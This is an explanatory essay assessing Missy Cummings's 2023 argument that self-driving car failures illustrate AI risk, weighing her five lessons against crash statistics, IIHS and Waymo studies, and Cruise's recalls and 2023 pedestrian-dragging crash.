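# Missy Cummings on what self-driving car failures teach about AI risk

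## The 2023 essay and its argument

Mary "Missy" Cummings is an American engineer who studies how people work with automated machines. She published *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* in IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, in July 2023 (on July 30, according to a reprint in Machine Learning Times (2023)). Six months earlier she had left her job as senior safety adviser at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls. In the essay she draws five lessons from the failures of automated cars and applies them to artificial intelligence in general, including language models such as the one behind ChatGPT.

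### The author

Cummings came to the subject as a pilot. She joined the US Navy in 1988, and in 1994 she became one of the first American women selected to fly the F/A-18 Hornet (Carnegie Council, 2021). In her earlier aircraft, the A-4, she had direct control over the surfaces that steer the plane, but in the F/A-18 her stick inputs went through a computer. She told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that one person a month died on average in her three years on the F/A-18, and she attributed all of those deaths to problems between pilot and machine. That experience led her to return to university for a doctorate in systems engineering, and she later taught at MIT and Duke.

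Much of the 2023 essay, apart from the material on language models, already appears in *Hands Off*, Cummings's (2016) testimony to a US Senate committee. She called self-driving cars "absolutely not ready for widespread deployment." Google had advertised two million miles without an accident, and she pointed out that New York's taxis cover that distance in a day and a half. She wanted NHTSA to lead a testing program for extreme conditions and manufacturers to publish their test data. She also doubted that the agency had enough people who understood the technology.

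NHTSA hired Cummings in late 2021. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called her record "extremely biased against Tesla," according to Fortune's *An engineering professor warned that people trust self-driving technology*, and she received threats. In January 2022 the agency required her to recuse herself from matters involving Tesla. She left a year later for George Mason University, where she directs the center for autonomy and robotics. In an interview for the university's *From ChatGPT to Tesla's Autopilot* (2023), she said she liked Tesla's cars but hated the Autopilot feature.

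### Driverless cars in July 2023

The essay appeared eleven days before a contested vote. Cruise (a General Motors subsidiary) and Waymo (owned by Google's parent, Alphabet) were running robotaxis in San Francisco. A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself within a set area with no human driver in the car. Both companies could already give free driverless rides across the city at any hour. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, let Cruise charge for driverless rides only in parts of the city and only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and required Waymo to have a safety driver in the car whenever it charged a fare (CPUC, 2023).

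The fleets were small. Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023) put Waymo's fleet at 250 cars and Cruise's at 300 at night and 100 by day. Cruise had larger plans, and its chief executive said on a July earnings call that the city could handle "several thousand" of its cars (Mission Local, 2023). San Francisco's transportation officials objected in a letter to the commission, calling driverless cars a "developmental technology" (quoted in Transport Topics). The commission postponed its decision twice that summer, then voted three to one on August 10 to let both companies charge for driverless rides around the clock.

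### Driver assistance and the 25 deaths

Robotaxis were the smaller part of the industry. Millions of privately owned cars had driver assistance, which is software that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road at all times and is responsible for stepping in. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example. These systems are Level 2 on the industry's automation scale, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Robotaxis fall within Levels 3 to 5, which cover what NHTSA calls automated driving systems. Those aim to do all the driving, within defined conditions, without the driver's involvement.

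The distinction also affects what the public knows about crashes. In June 2021 NHTSA issued its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes that happen while driving automation is on or within 30 seconds after it was on. The reporting threshold is lower for automated driving systems. Under the 2022 terms, a robotaxi company had to report any crash with property damage or injury, while a maker of driver assistance had to report only more serious ones, such as those involving a death, a hospital trip, an air bag deployment or a tow truck. NHTSA warns in *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that the totals are not adjusted for how many miles each fleet drives.

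A recall is the formal correction of a safety defect that NHTSA or a manufacturer has found. For driving software, it is usually an update sent to the cars rather than a repair at a dealership. In February 2023 Tesla recalled more than 360,000 cars this way, and Musk complained that "recall" was the wrong word.

Cummings wrote that automotive AI in the United States had links to "at least 25 confirmed deaths," but she did not list them. Official figures from the time make the number plausible and show that most of the deaths involved driver assistance. Business Today's *US opens special probe into fatal Tesla crash* (2023), a Reuters story published eleven days before the essay, counted 22 deaths in NHTSA's special investigations of Tesla crashes since 2016. By August 11 the count in Free Malaysia Today's *US opens investigation into fatal Tesla crash in Virginia* (2023) was 23. NHTSA also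 collected crash reports under its Standing General Order. Its *Summary Report* (2022) on driver assistance covered 392 crashes through mid-May 2022, six of them fatal, and left out a seventh fatal crash because of a blank field in the form. Five of the six deaths occurred in Teslas and one in a Ford, according to Fortune (2022), which added that Teslas were involved in ten of the next eleven deaths. NHTSA's companion *Summary Report* (2022) on automated driving systems counted 130 crashes, one with serious injuries, and mentioned no deaths.

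The known exception came before the reporting order, in March 2018, when a test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the car's automated driving system, and a human supervisor was at the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the federal accident investigators' report on the crash. Herzberg's death, the Ford death and the 22 Tesla deaths total 24, so Cummings may have counted in roughly this way, though that is a guess.

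The word "confirmed" fits the deaths better than it fits their cause, because NHTSA opened its special investigations wherever it suspected that driver assistance was on. Most of the deaths were of people in Teslas who were supposed to be supervising, while the crashes that Cummings goes on to analyze mainly involved Cruise robotaxis, which had no supervising driver. Applying the 25 deaths to the argument about robotaxis would therefore give a wrong idea of their record in 2023.

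### How the two kinds of software work

Many times a second, the driving software of a 2023 robotaxi repeated a loop that engineers usually divided into perception, prediction and planning.

Perception turns raw measurements from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a label, a position and a speed. The labels come from neural networks, which engineers train on images that people have marked as "car," "pedestrian" or "tree." *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) explains this with a picture of a tiger. An algorithm breaks the image into edges, the places where light meets dark. After processing tens of thousands of similar images, it learns a statistical link between certain arrangements of edges and the label "tiger." Deep networks build up more complicated features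 than edges, but the principle is the same. Once an object has a label, the software can apply rules to it, such as stopping if there is an animal in the road.

The prediction step estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. It produces a set of possible paths with a probability for each, such as 80 percent that an oncoming car continues straight and 20 percent that it turns. The planning step then generates candidate paths for the robotaxi and scores them on collision risk, compliance with traffic law and comfort. The system converts the best-scoring path into steering and braking commands, then starts the loop again.

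A mistake early in the loop affects every step after it. Fortune (2018), citing investigators' preliminary findings, reported that in the Tempe crash, radar and lidar detected Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road, about six seconds before impact. The software labeled her an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and each label implies a different forecast of her path. The software did not determine that emergency braking was needed until 1.3 seconds before impact, and Uber had disabled the automatic braking.

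A language model takes the text so far, cut into short pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. During training, the developers show the model enormous amounts of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Cummings's description of the model as "consulting an archive" from its training is loose, because the finished model computes its answer from the weights without looking anything up.

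### The premise

Cummings's premise is that language models and self-driving cars are fundamentally the same kind of machine. Both, she wrote in IEEE Spectrum, use statistical reasoning to guess the next item, whether a word or a steering input, and give heavy weight to what came just before. A search box completes "now is the time" with the most likely ending, and a car may brake for a shadow on the road. In her account, neither system can "understand" the situation or allow for things it has not observed. They differ in the consequences of an error, which can be nonsense on a screen for a language model and a death for a car.

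Cummings says little in the essay about what "understand" means, but in her 2021 paper she distinguishes bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from sensor data, from top-down reasoning, which uses expectation and experience to supply what the sensors missed. For example, a driver on a snowy road sees fragments of a lane marking and infers the rest. She also ranks driving tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Staying between two clear lines is a skill, and stopping at a stop sign means applying a rule. Recognizing a stop sign half covered by a bush takes knowledge, and sorting out several contradictory signs takes expertise. She argues that machine learning does well at skill-based tasks when the sensors are reliable, but lacks the top-down reasoning that more uncertain tasks need.

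The premise contains two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first, that both systems are statistical predictors, is broadly true but doesn't settle much by itself. The argument depends mainly on the second, that statistical prediction cannot produce top-down reasoning. Not everyone accepted even the first claim. *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, a Scientific American opinion piece that also calls for strong regulation, insists on "fundamental differences" between language models and machines that drive on public roads.

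### The five lessons

In her order, the lessons are these:

1. Human errors in coding replace human errors in driving. The mistake moves from the end of the chain of events to the beginning, where it lies hidden until the wrong situation brings it out.
2. AI failures are hard to predict. No set of training images covers every scene, so a car may behave differently on the same street when the sun moves, just as a language model's answer may change when the user reorders the words of a question.
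3. Probability estimates are not judgment. The software produces a best guess even when it has too little information, and it has no means of telling whether the guess is good enough to act on.
4. Maintaining AI matters as much as creating it. Streets, vehicles and language change, and a model loses accuracy as the world moves away from its training data, a problem that engineers call model drift.
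5. AI affects the whole system around it. A robotaxi that stops when it cannot resolve a scene may protect its passenger and still block the fire engine behind it.

Cummings meant the list to apply beyond self-driving cars. In *Deploying AI*, a set of slides on the website of the US standards institute NIST, she offered the same five points as lessons for "any kind of algorithmic decision maker."

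The five lessons overlap. Two Cruise crashes, one during a left turn and one into the back of a bus, appear under the first lesson as examples of faulty software. The left-turn crash appears again under the third as a failure of judgment, and the bus crash under the fourth as a case of drift. A crash can have several causes, but this repetition means that the lessons share some of their evidence. Treating these crashes as examples of "coding error" also stretches the term, which normally means a mistake in instructions that a programmer wrote. When a network has learned the wrong thing from its data, there may be no faulty line of code.

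### Facts, forecasts and recommendations

Cummings moves quickly between what has happened, what will happen and what governments ought to do, and each needs a different kind of test.

Her factual claims can be checked against records. Besides the 25 deaths, she says that self-driving cars have rear-end collisions at roughly twice the rate of human drivers, that bad software caused several crashes she names, and that the industry misuses a well-known statistic blaming drivers for 94 percent of accidents. She also says that US agencies lack staff who understand AI.

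Some of the essay's seemingly factual statements don't specify a time period. For example, Cummings writes that language models "simply cannot cope with a lack of information." If she means the models of 2023, later progress doesn't affect the claim, but if she means any model that could be built by the same method, a system that copes well would refute it. She was more careful on a similar point in her 2021 paper, where she described such abilities as out of reach "at least for the foreseeable future."

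Cummings's forecasts are mostly conditional. She expects that without regulation and clear standards, companies will cut corners to reach the market. She also expects language models and other generative AI to struggle, as self-driving cars do, when the world does not match their training data. She says the public may turn against robotaxis if a stalled one keeps a dying person from the hospital. None of these forecasts comes with a number or a deadline, so evidence can make them more or less plausible but can hardly prove or disprove them. She was blunter in the George Mason interview that February. Asked when self-driving technology would be ready, she said, "We're not even close."

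Cummings based her recommendations on the view that companies should not police themselves. She wanted agencies to define the conditions under which an AI system may operate, issue permits on that basis, and, where the danger is clear, set limits without waiting for industry. California already had a version of this for robotaxis, which needed permits from both the Department of Motor Vehicles and the utilities commission. Cummings wanted officials who could judge what companies told them to apply the approach to AI more widely. To get such officials, she proposed better pay, placements in university laboratories, and scholarships for students who agree to work for the government after graduating.

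Cummings opposed banning autonomous vehicles and called it "irresponsible" to demand a ban or even a pause on AI. She was impatient with people who said machines could already outsmart humans, and complained that they and the industry dominated the debate. She saw the danger in systems already on the road that were less capable than their makers claimed, overseen by regulators who could not distinguish those claims from what the systems could actually do.

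## Coding errors, phantom braking and crash rates

Cummings starts her first lesson by objecting to how people who favor self-driving cars often use an NHTSA statistic. They cite the agency's figure that drivers cause 94 percent of accidents, and infer that most accidents would disappear without drivers. She points out that NHTSA had warned against this reading. In the passage she quotes in IEEE Spectrum, the agency describes the driver's error as only "the last event in the crash causal chain." Poor lighting or a badly designed road may have come before it. A driver who misses an unlit bend has made an error, but the bend will still be unlit when software is driving. Cummings is right to object, because the 94 percent counts crashes that ended with a human mistake. It doesn't measure how many of them a computer would have avoided or how many new ones it would cause.

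Cummings claims that human error moves to the start of the chain and lies latent in the code, and she supports this with four crashes that she blames on faulty software. A Pony.ai driverless car hit a sign in October 2021, and a TuSimple truck hit a concrete barrier in April 2022. The other two are the Cruise left-turn and bus crashes.

Cummings is more critical of the 94 percent figure than of her own examples. If a crash has many causes, blaming only the first is as much a mistake as blaming only the last. She also says latent errors are "far harder to mitigate," which is only partly true. They are harder to find because nobody sees them until something goes wrong, but once a company finds one, it can correct every car in the fleet, which it can't do with human drivers.

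Her argument also conflates the claim that software errors cause crashes with the claim that robotaxis will therefore be no safer than people. A handful of examples is enough to establish the first, but the second is about how many crashes happen per mile, which no number of examples can settle.

### Cummings's crash rates

Cummings later compared the crash rates of self-driving cars and human drivers. Business Insider's *Ex-fighter pilot, now researcher, challenges autonomous vehicle safety* described a 2023 preprint of her results, in which Cruise had eight nonfatal crashes for every one by human drivers and Waymo had four. A later version covers crashes in California from December 2021 to November 2023. According to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025), average human drivers had 224 nonfatal crashes per 100 million miles on non-interstate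 roads, and rideshare drivers had nearly 1,400. Waymo had about 1,000, while Cruise and Zoox (a robotaxi company owned by Amazon) had rates as high as 3,000 and 4,000.

Cummings told the magazine that Waymo was at best on par with rideshare drivers, who she said were four to six times as dangerous as the average driver. She accepted that the robotaxis had driven too few miles for the comparisons to be statistically significant, so she gave more weight to the causes of the crashes than to the rates.

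The bigger problem, which more miles would not have fixed, is that the robotaxi figures include minor contact that the human figures usually leave out. Until June 2025, robotaxi companies had to report nearly any physical contact to NHTSA. One report in the federal database describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human crash figures come from police reports, which usually require an injury or about $1,000 of damage. Federal researchers estimate that more than half of all crashes, and about a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police.

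The rideshare figure should have raised suspicion, because it implies that ordinary people become six times as likely to crash when they drive for Uber. Tiredness and busy streets may explain some of the gap, but differences in counting probably explain a good part of it.

Cummings's comparison may also count human and robotaxi crashes differently. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and a robotaxi company counts its own vehicles. Waymo gives the national figures for 2022 as 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles. Cummings's human figure works out at 2.24 per million miles, which is closer to the first, so it may count crashes, though this is a guess from the size of the number. If it does, the comparison makes people look almost twice as safe as they are.

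### The IIHS study

In July 2026, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, tried to make a fair comparison in *Rise of the machines*. They started with 1,692 federal reports filed between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads or under manual driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car, which left 736.

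They read the written account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and well-known brand. At least two of the three had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case. They counted "maybe" cases as reportable, which makes the robotaxis look worse. They judged only 159 of the 736 crashes, or 22 percent, to be reportable. Waymo accounted for 89 of these, including 64 with no human driver in the car.

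For comparison, they used police-reported crashes from the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways, where driverless Waymos did not yet operate. The table gives crash involvements per million miles.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
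| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result rests on only two crashes, so it means very little. The San Francisco result matters more, because the city is the hardest of the four places to drive and Waymo's advantage there was about half what it was in Phoenix. The Phoenix comparison also slightly favors Waymo, since Arizona police record crashes with as little as $300 of damage, which raises the human crash rate. On the other hand, the human figure for San Francisco includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city.

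If people had driven Waymo's mileage in each city at that city's human crash rate, they would have had about 192 crashes, compared with Waymo's 64. The overall figure is therefore not explained by the mix of cities, even though Phoenix supplied more than half of Waymo's miles.

The weak point is the judgment about what a reasonable person would report, which Teoh and colleagues acknowledge is subjective. Their one check was police involvement, which the federal data showed for 68 percent of the crashes they had coded as reportable and 16 percent of those they had coded as not reportable, so their coding reflected a real difference between the crashes.

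The same coding can be used to adjust Cummings's rates very roughly. It classed about 18 percent of Waymo's incidents, 35 percent of Cruise's and 19 percent of Zoox's as reportable. Multiplying her rates by these shares gives Waymo about 180 per 100 million miles, below her figure of 224 for the average driver. Cruise's rate is still about 1,060 and Zoox's about 750. The adjusted rates aren't reliable, because the places and dates don't match exactly and Cruise and Zoox drove mostly on crowded city streets. But they suggest that her alarm was misplaced for Waymo and may have been justified for Cruise and Zoox.

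### Waymo's figures and their limits

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles in Atlanta and the four areas above. It counts crashes by outcome, which avoids most of the problems with minor contacts. Waymo had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes in which any vehicle's air bag went off, the rates were 0.29 and 1.61. Both Waymo rates are 82 percent lower. Its rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 95 percent lower, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

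The size of these reductions depends a good deal on the human crash rate used for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and reports a 90 percent reduction, while the IIHS researchers put the human rate for the wider region at 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are reasonable, but together with the difference in area they make Waymo's benchmark five times as high. Measured against the IIHS figure, Waymo's rate would still be lower than the human one, but by about half rather than 90 percent.

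Waymo also supplies the mileage. No federal rule requires companies to report miles, so the IIHS researchers took theirs from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a paper by Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo staff. Relying on a company's own mileage is a poor way to produce a safety statistic, but it is unlikely to explain the result, because Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage about threefold to eliminate the gap in the IIHS study.

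Empty cars are a more serious problem for the injury figures, because a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. In the IIHS data, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car, and 81 percent of those caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent of the crashes with people on board. However, air bags go off whether or not anyone is in the seat, and the reduction in air-bag crashes is just as large.

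The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a robotaxi can beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. It also includes older cars with fewer safety features. Insurance claims can partly correct for the older cars by limiting the comparison to recent models. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles, done with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

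None of this applies to other companies. Cruise had 50 reportable crashes in the IIHS data and Zoox had 10, but neither published the mileage needed to turn those counts into comparable rates. IIHS president David Harkey was careful to say in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars are safer "on a limited scale."

Waymo's 50 million miles are too few to show whether its fatal crash rate differs from that of human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS data had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one for every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had 1.1 involvements. It had none, but a fleet with the same rate as human drivers would also have had none over that distance about a third of the time.

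The same rate gives about six over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's true rate were half the human one, it could expect three. But human drivers covering that distance would have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time by chance, so even a halving would be hard to distinguish from luck. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Six months before the IIHS study came out, Zipper (2026) answered "We don't know" in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* That answer was right about deaths and still is, but it is now too cautious about ordinary crashes and injuries, at least for Waymo.

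### Phantom braking

Phantom braking is sudden hard braking for no visible reason. It is Cummings's main example of a failure that nobody predicted. It also shows how a software error can cause a crash that looks like the other driver's fault, as when a self-driving car brakes for a shadow and the driver behind runs into it.

Phantom braking is partly the result of a trade-off. Driving software can't detect objects with certainty, so its developers have to decide how likely an obstacle must be before the car brakes. If they set that threshold too high, the car will sometimes fail to stop for a person, and if they set it too low, it will stop for shadows. In Cummings's California study, according to Land Line, only 10 percent of the crashes came from a car failing to detect an object, while about half involved a car detecting something that wasn't there. That is roughly what one would expect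 if the companies had chosen to err on the side of braking. The damage is usually small at city speeds, but Cummings worries much more about driverless trucks, which can jackknife when they brake hard on a highway.

The complaint figures in Cummings's essay are about driver assistance, not robotaxis. In May 2022 NHTSA wrote to Tesla that it had received 758 complaints of phantom braking in Model 3 and Model Y cars. These complaints are owners' accounts rather than confirmed defects, and the total can't be turned into a rate without mileage figures. It is unclear whether the agency's inquiry led to a finding.

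NHTSA's inquiry into Cruise determined that the company's cars had contributed to 10 reported crashes, four of which injured a pedestrian, cyclist or other exposed road user. In August 2024 Cruise recalled its whole US fleet. The recall notice listed three ways the cars could brake unexpectedly: the software could wrongly predict the path of a vehicle following close behind, the sensors could lose precision when that vehicle was very near, or the car could react wrongly to a supposed risk ahead. In 2023 Cummings had called the cause of phantom braking "still a mystery." The recall explained much of it, at least for Cruise. It is also better evidence than anything in her essay that latent software errors cause crashes.

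### Twice the share or twice the rate

In IEEE Spectrum, Cummings concluded from phantom braking that self-driving cars now appear to have "roughly twice the rate of rear-end collisions" of cars driven by people. "Rate" could mean rear-end collisions per mile or the proportion of a car's crashes that are rear-end collisions. Only the per-mile figure measures how likely a rear-end collision is.

The IIHS numbers show how far apart the two can be. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 13 were two-vehicle crashes in which the other vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, which is 20 percent. For people it was 96,452 out of 900,509, or 11 percent. So the share was nearly double. To get the rate per mile, multiply each share by the total crash rate:

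- Waymo: 0.20 × 1.28 = 0.26 per million miles
- Human drivers: 0.107 × 4.06 = 0.43 per million miles

Crashes in which the vehicle was hit from behind made up 1.9 times as large a share of Waymo's total as of human drivers', but Waymo's total crash rate was only 0.32 times the human rate. Multiplying the two gives about 0.6, so other drivers ran into the back of Waymos 40 percent less often per mile than they ran into the back of one another. The share was higher because Waymo's rate for other crashes was even further below the human rate. Waymos hit the vehicle in front only twice in 50 million miles, a rate 91 percent below the human one.

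Thirteen crashes is a small number, though, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio is wide, running from 0.35 to 1.03. It just includes 1, which would mean no reduction, but it excludes a doubling.

Waymo's larger data set has the same pattern, but more extreme. Rear-end collisions made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of human drivers'. Yet Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169.

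Cummings's essay does not name a source for "twice," but she was probably comparing the share of crashes that were rear-end collisions, not the number per mile. Her later study, as Land Line reported it, plainly compared shares: nearly half of the robotaxi crashes were rear-end collisions, "about twice the rate of human driver crashes." In a 2020 study by Petrović and colleagues, published before the essay and listed in a review by Pokorny and Høye, rear-end collisions were 64 percent of crashes for automated cars and 28 percent for conventional ones. The per-mile comparisons of the time had given larger multiples, of 2.6 for Google's cars in 2017 and 4.8 for all companies testing in California.

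That last multiple is a reason to take her worry seriously. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, studied California's reports from October 2014 to March 2020, when the cars were test vehicles, usually with a person at the wheel. For human drivers he used a project that put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers, so minor collisions were counted for both groups. Other vehicles hit the automated cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 for the volunteers. In those years, then, automated cars were hit from behind more often per mile, and not just in a larger share of their crashes.

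Some of that gap came from where the cars drove. The volunteers' rate in business and industrial areas was 7.6, not significantly different from Waymo's 10.4. Cruise, which tested in downtown San Francisco, had a rate of 43.6.

Goodall also checked whether the cars were moving when the other vehicle hit them. On city and business streets, the crash rate for moving automated cars was not statistically significantly higher than for human drivers. The clear difference was in stopped cars, which had 8.9 crashes per million miles in business areas, compared with 1.8 for volunteer drivers. He concluded that where and when the automated cars stopped was a more likely cause than hard braking. For instance, a car that stops fully before turning right on red may surprise a driver behind who expected it to roll through.

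The two main companies differed, however, with Waymo's cars standing still in 79 percent of these crashes and Cruise's in only 30 percent. Most of Cruise's cars were moving, which fits the braking defect that led to its recall four years later.

The IIHS result is compatible with Goodall's, because he counted every bump and the IIHS researchers counted only crashes worth reporting. Waymos may still get more light taps from behind than other cars do. Waymo's comparison and the police figures also leave out vehicles that made no contact. If a robotaxi brakes for a shadow and the car behind it stops in time but is hit by a third car, the collision doesn't count against the robotaxi. None of these crash rates would capture the kind of pileup "further back" that Cummings had mentioned.

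## Unfamiliar situations, software updates and stalled fleets

Cummings's last three lessons describe one chain of events. When a car meets a situation its software handles badly, it either acts on a wrong guess or stops. Every car in the fleet runs the same software and relies on the same remote staff, so one fault can cause trouble in many places at once. Her two main cases, both from Cruise, involve wrong guesses.

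### The left turn

On June 3, 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic. A Toyota Prius was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns, where the speed limit was 25 mph. The Cruise software predicted that the Prius would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard, and the car stopped in the middle of the intersection. The Prius went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side, injuring passengers in both cars.

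Cruise recalled 80 cars but defended the software. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) describes the crash as the only one of its kind in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic, and notes that the police put most of the fault on the other driver. The defense is somewhat persuasive, since many people would also expect a car in a right-turn lane to turn right. But Cummings, citing a report by the car safety expert Michael Woon, says the Prius was going too fast to make the turn. If so, its speed should have counted heavily against the prediction that it would turn.

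Cummings uses the crash to argue that probability estimates are no substitute for judgment, but it is weak evidence for that. Stopping was right only if the Prius turned, so the decision could only be as good as the estimate of whether it would. One bad estimate doesn't show that better ones would fail too. Cruise disabled these turns across its fleet, and on July 6 it released an update that it said would have chosen a path that avoided the crash.

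### The bus

In the second case, on March 23, 2023, a Cruise car going about 10 mph hit the back of an articulated city bus, a long bus with a flexible joint in the middle (Wessling, 2023, *Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis in response to crash with bus*). Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum that a faulty model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and had rejected lidar data that showed the correct position. She treats the crash as an example of model drift.

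Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) gives a different account. As the bus pulled out of a stop, the software detected both sections. The bus then moved into the car's lane, and its rear section hid the front one. The software predicted that the hidden front would keep moving forward and that the rear would follow it. But the bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late.

The filing doesn't mention rejected lidar data, but the two accounts are partly compatible. The sensors presumably registered the rear section slowing, but the software gave more weight to its forecast for the part they could no longer detect.

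This was a design error rather than drift, since the software already recognized articulated buses and nothing about the buses had changed. Cruise traced the error to a software release on January 12, ten weeks before the crash, and corrected it with another update to all 300 cars two days after the crash. Cruise isn't neutral, but a company looking for an excuse would more likely have blamed an unusual bus than its own recent release.

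The case still supports Cummings's broader point about upkeep, though not in the way she intended, because here the upkeep caused the fault. It also supports the industry's reply. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, expected recalls to become commonplace and saw this as an advantage over human drivers, because "our entire fleet of AVs is able to rapidly improve" (quoted by Wessling).

### The crash of October 2, 2023

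Two months after the essay, a Cruise car in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, then dragged her along the road. Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to investigate. The sequence below follows *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), in which Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their findings into a single timeline.

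The car, which had no passengers, and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side at a green light while a woman was crossing against the signal on the far side of the intersection. The software predicted that she would be out of the car's lane in time, so the car kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in front of it. She cleared the lane, but oncoming traffic then stopped her in front of the Nissan. The software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility.

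The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise did. The Cruise software soon lost continuous track of her. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 21 feet ahead, and braking immediately would have avoided hitting her. The software sent the command to brake half a second after she entered the lane, once it detected that something was in the road. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped with her underneath.

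Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions and to stay where they were after others, depending partly on where the impact was. The woman was so close that the car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of her. The software classified the impact as a side collision and ordered the car to pull over. A map error contributed by keeping the software from recognizing that the car was already in the outermost lane.

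The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software never classified them as part of a person. The car stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a problem with the car's motion. Otherwise it might have continued for as much as 100 feet. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over.

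These two crashes are better evidence for Cummings's third lesson than the left turn is. In the bus crash, the software relied too much on something that had gone out of view, while in the pedestrian crash it gave too little weight to someone who had been in view two seconds earlier. A person knows that a pedestrian who has just been hit must still be nearby. Cummings says machine learning lacks this kind of top-down reasoning. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the system was working as designed but the design was inadequate.

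Koopman also suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have pressured Cruise to get its cars out of traffic quickly. That is conjecture, but if he is right, an attempt to keep the streets clear contributed to the dragging.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 cars and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. No single car would drive that far, but a large fleet would. Over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026, an uncorrected fault of this kind would cause about 3 to 27 such collisions.

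### How Cruise's service ended

Cruise's handling of the crash did at least as much damage as the crash itself. Company staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next morning, and the department later said that they had failed to disclose the dragging. According to the law firm's findings, which Cruise published in January 2024, more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials the day after the crash. The company planned to play a 45-second video without commentary, but connection problems in three meetings probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. The law firm found no proof of an intent to deceive.

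The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24 percent of its workforce. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis on December 10, 2024 (Mathews, 2024, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*), after investing more than $10 billion. It cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition (Reuters, 2024, *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business*). It did not give the crash as a reason, but losing its permits can't have helped Cruise compete.

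### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recalls are a better test of the upkeep lesson, because the record shows what happened after some of the updates.

| Recall | What the cars did | Vehicles | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passed stopped school buses | 3,067 | More violations, then an NHTSA query |
| June 2026 | Entered closed ramps and freeway construction zones | Nearly 3,900 | Similar incidents in October and November |
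| November 2026 | Drove in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No fix yet; cars stay off freeways |
| November 2026 | Mishandled police hand signals | 4,488 | Waymo completed an update on November 6 |

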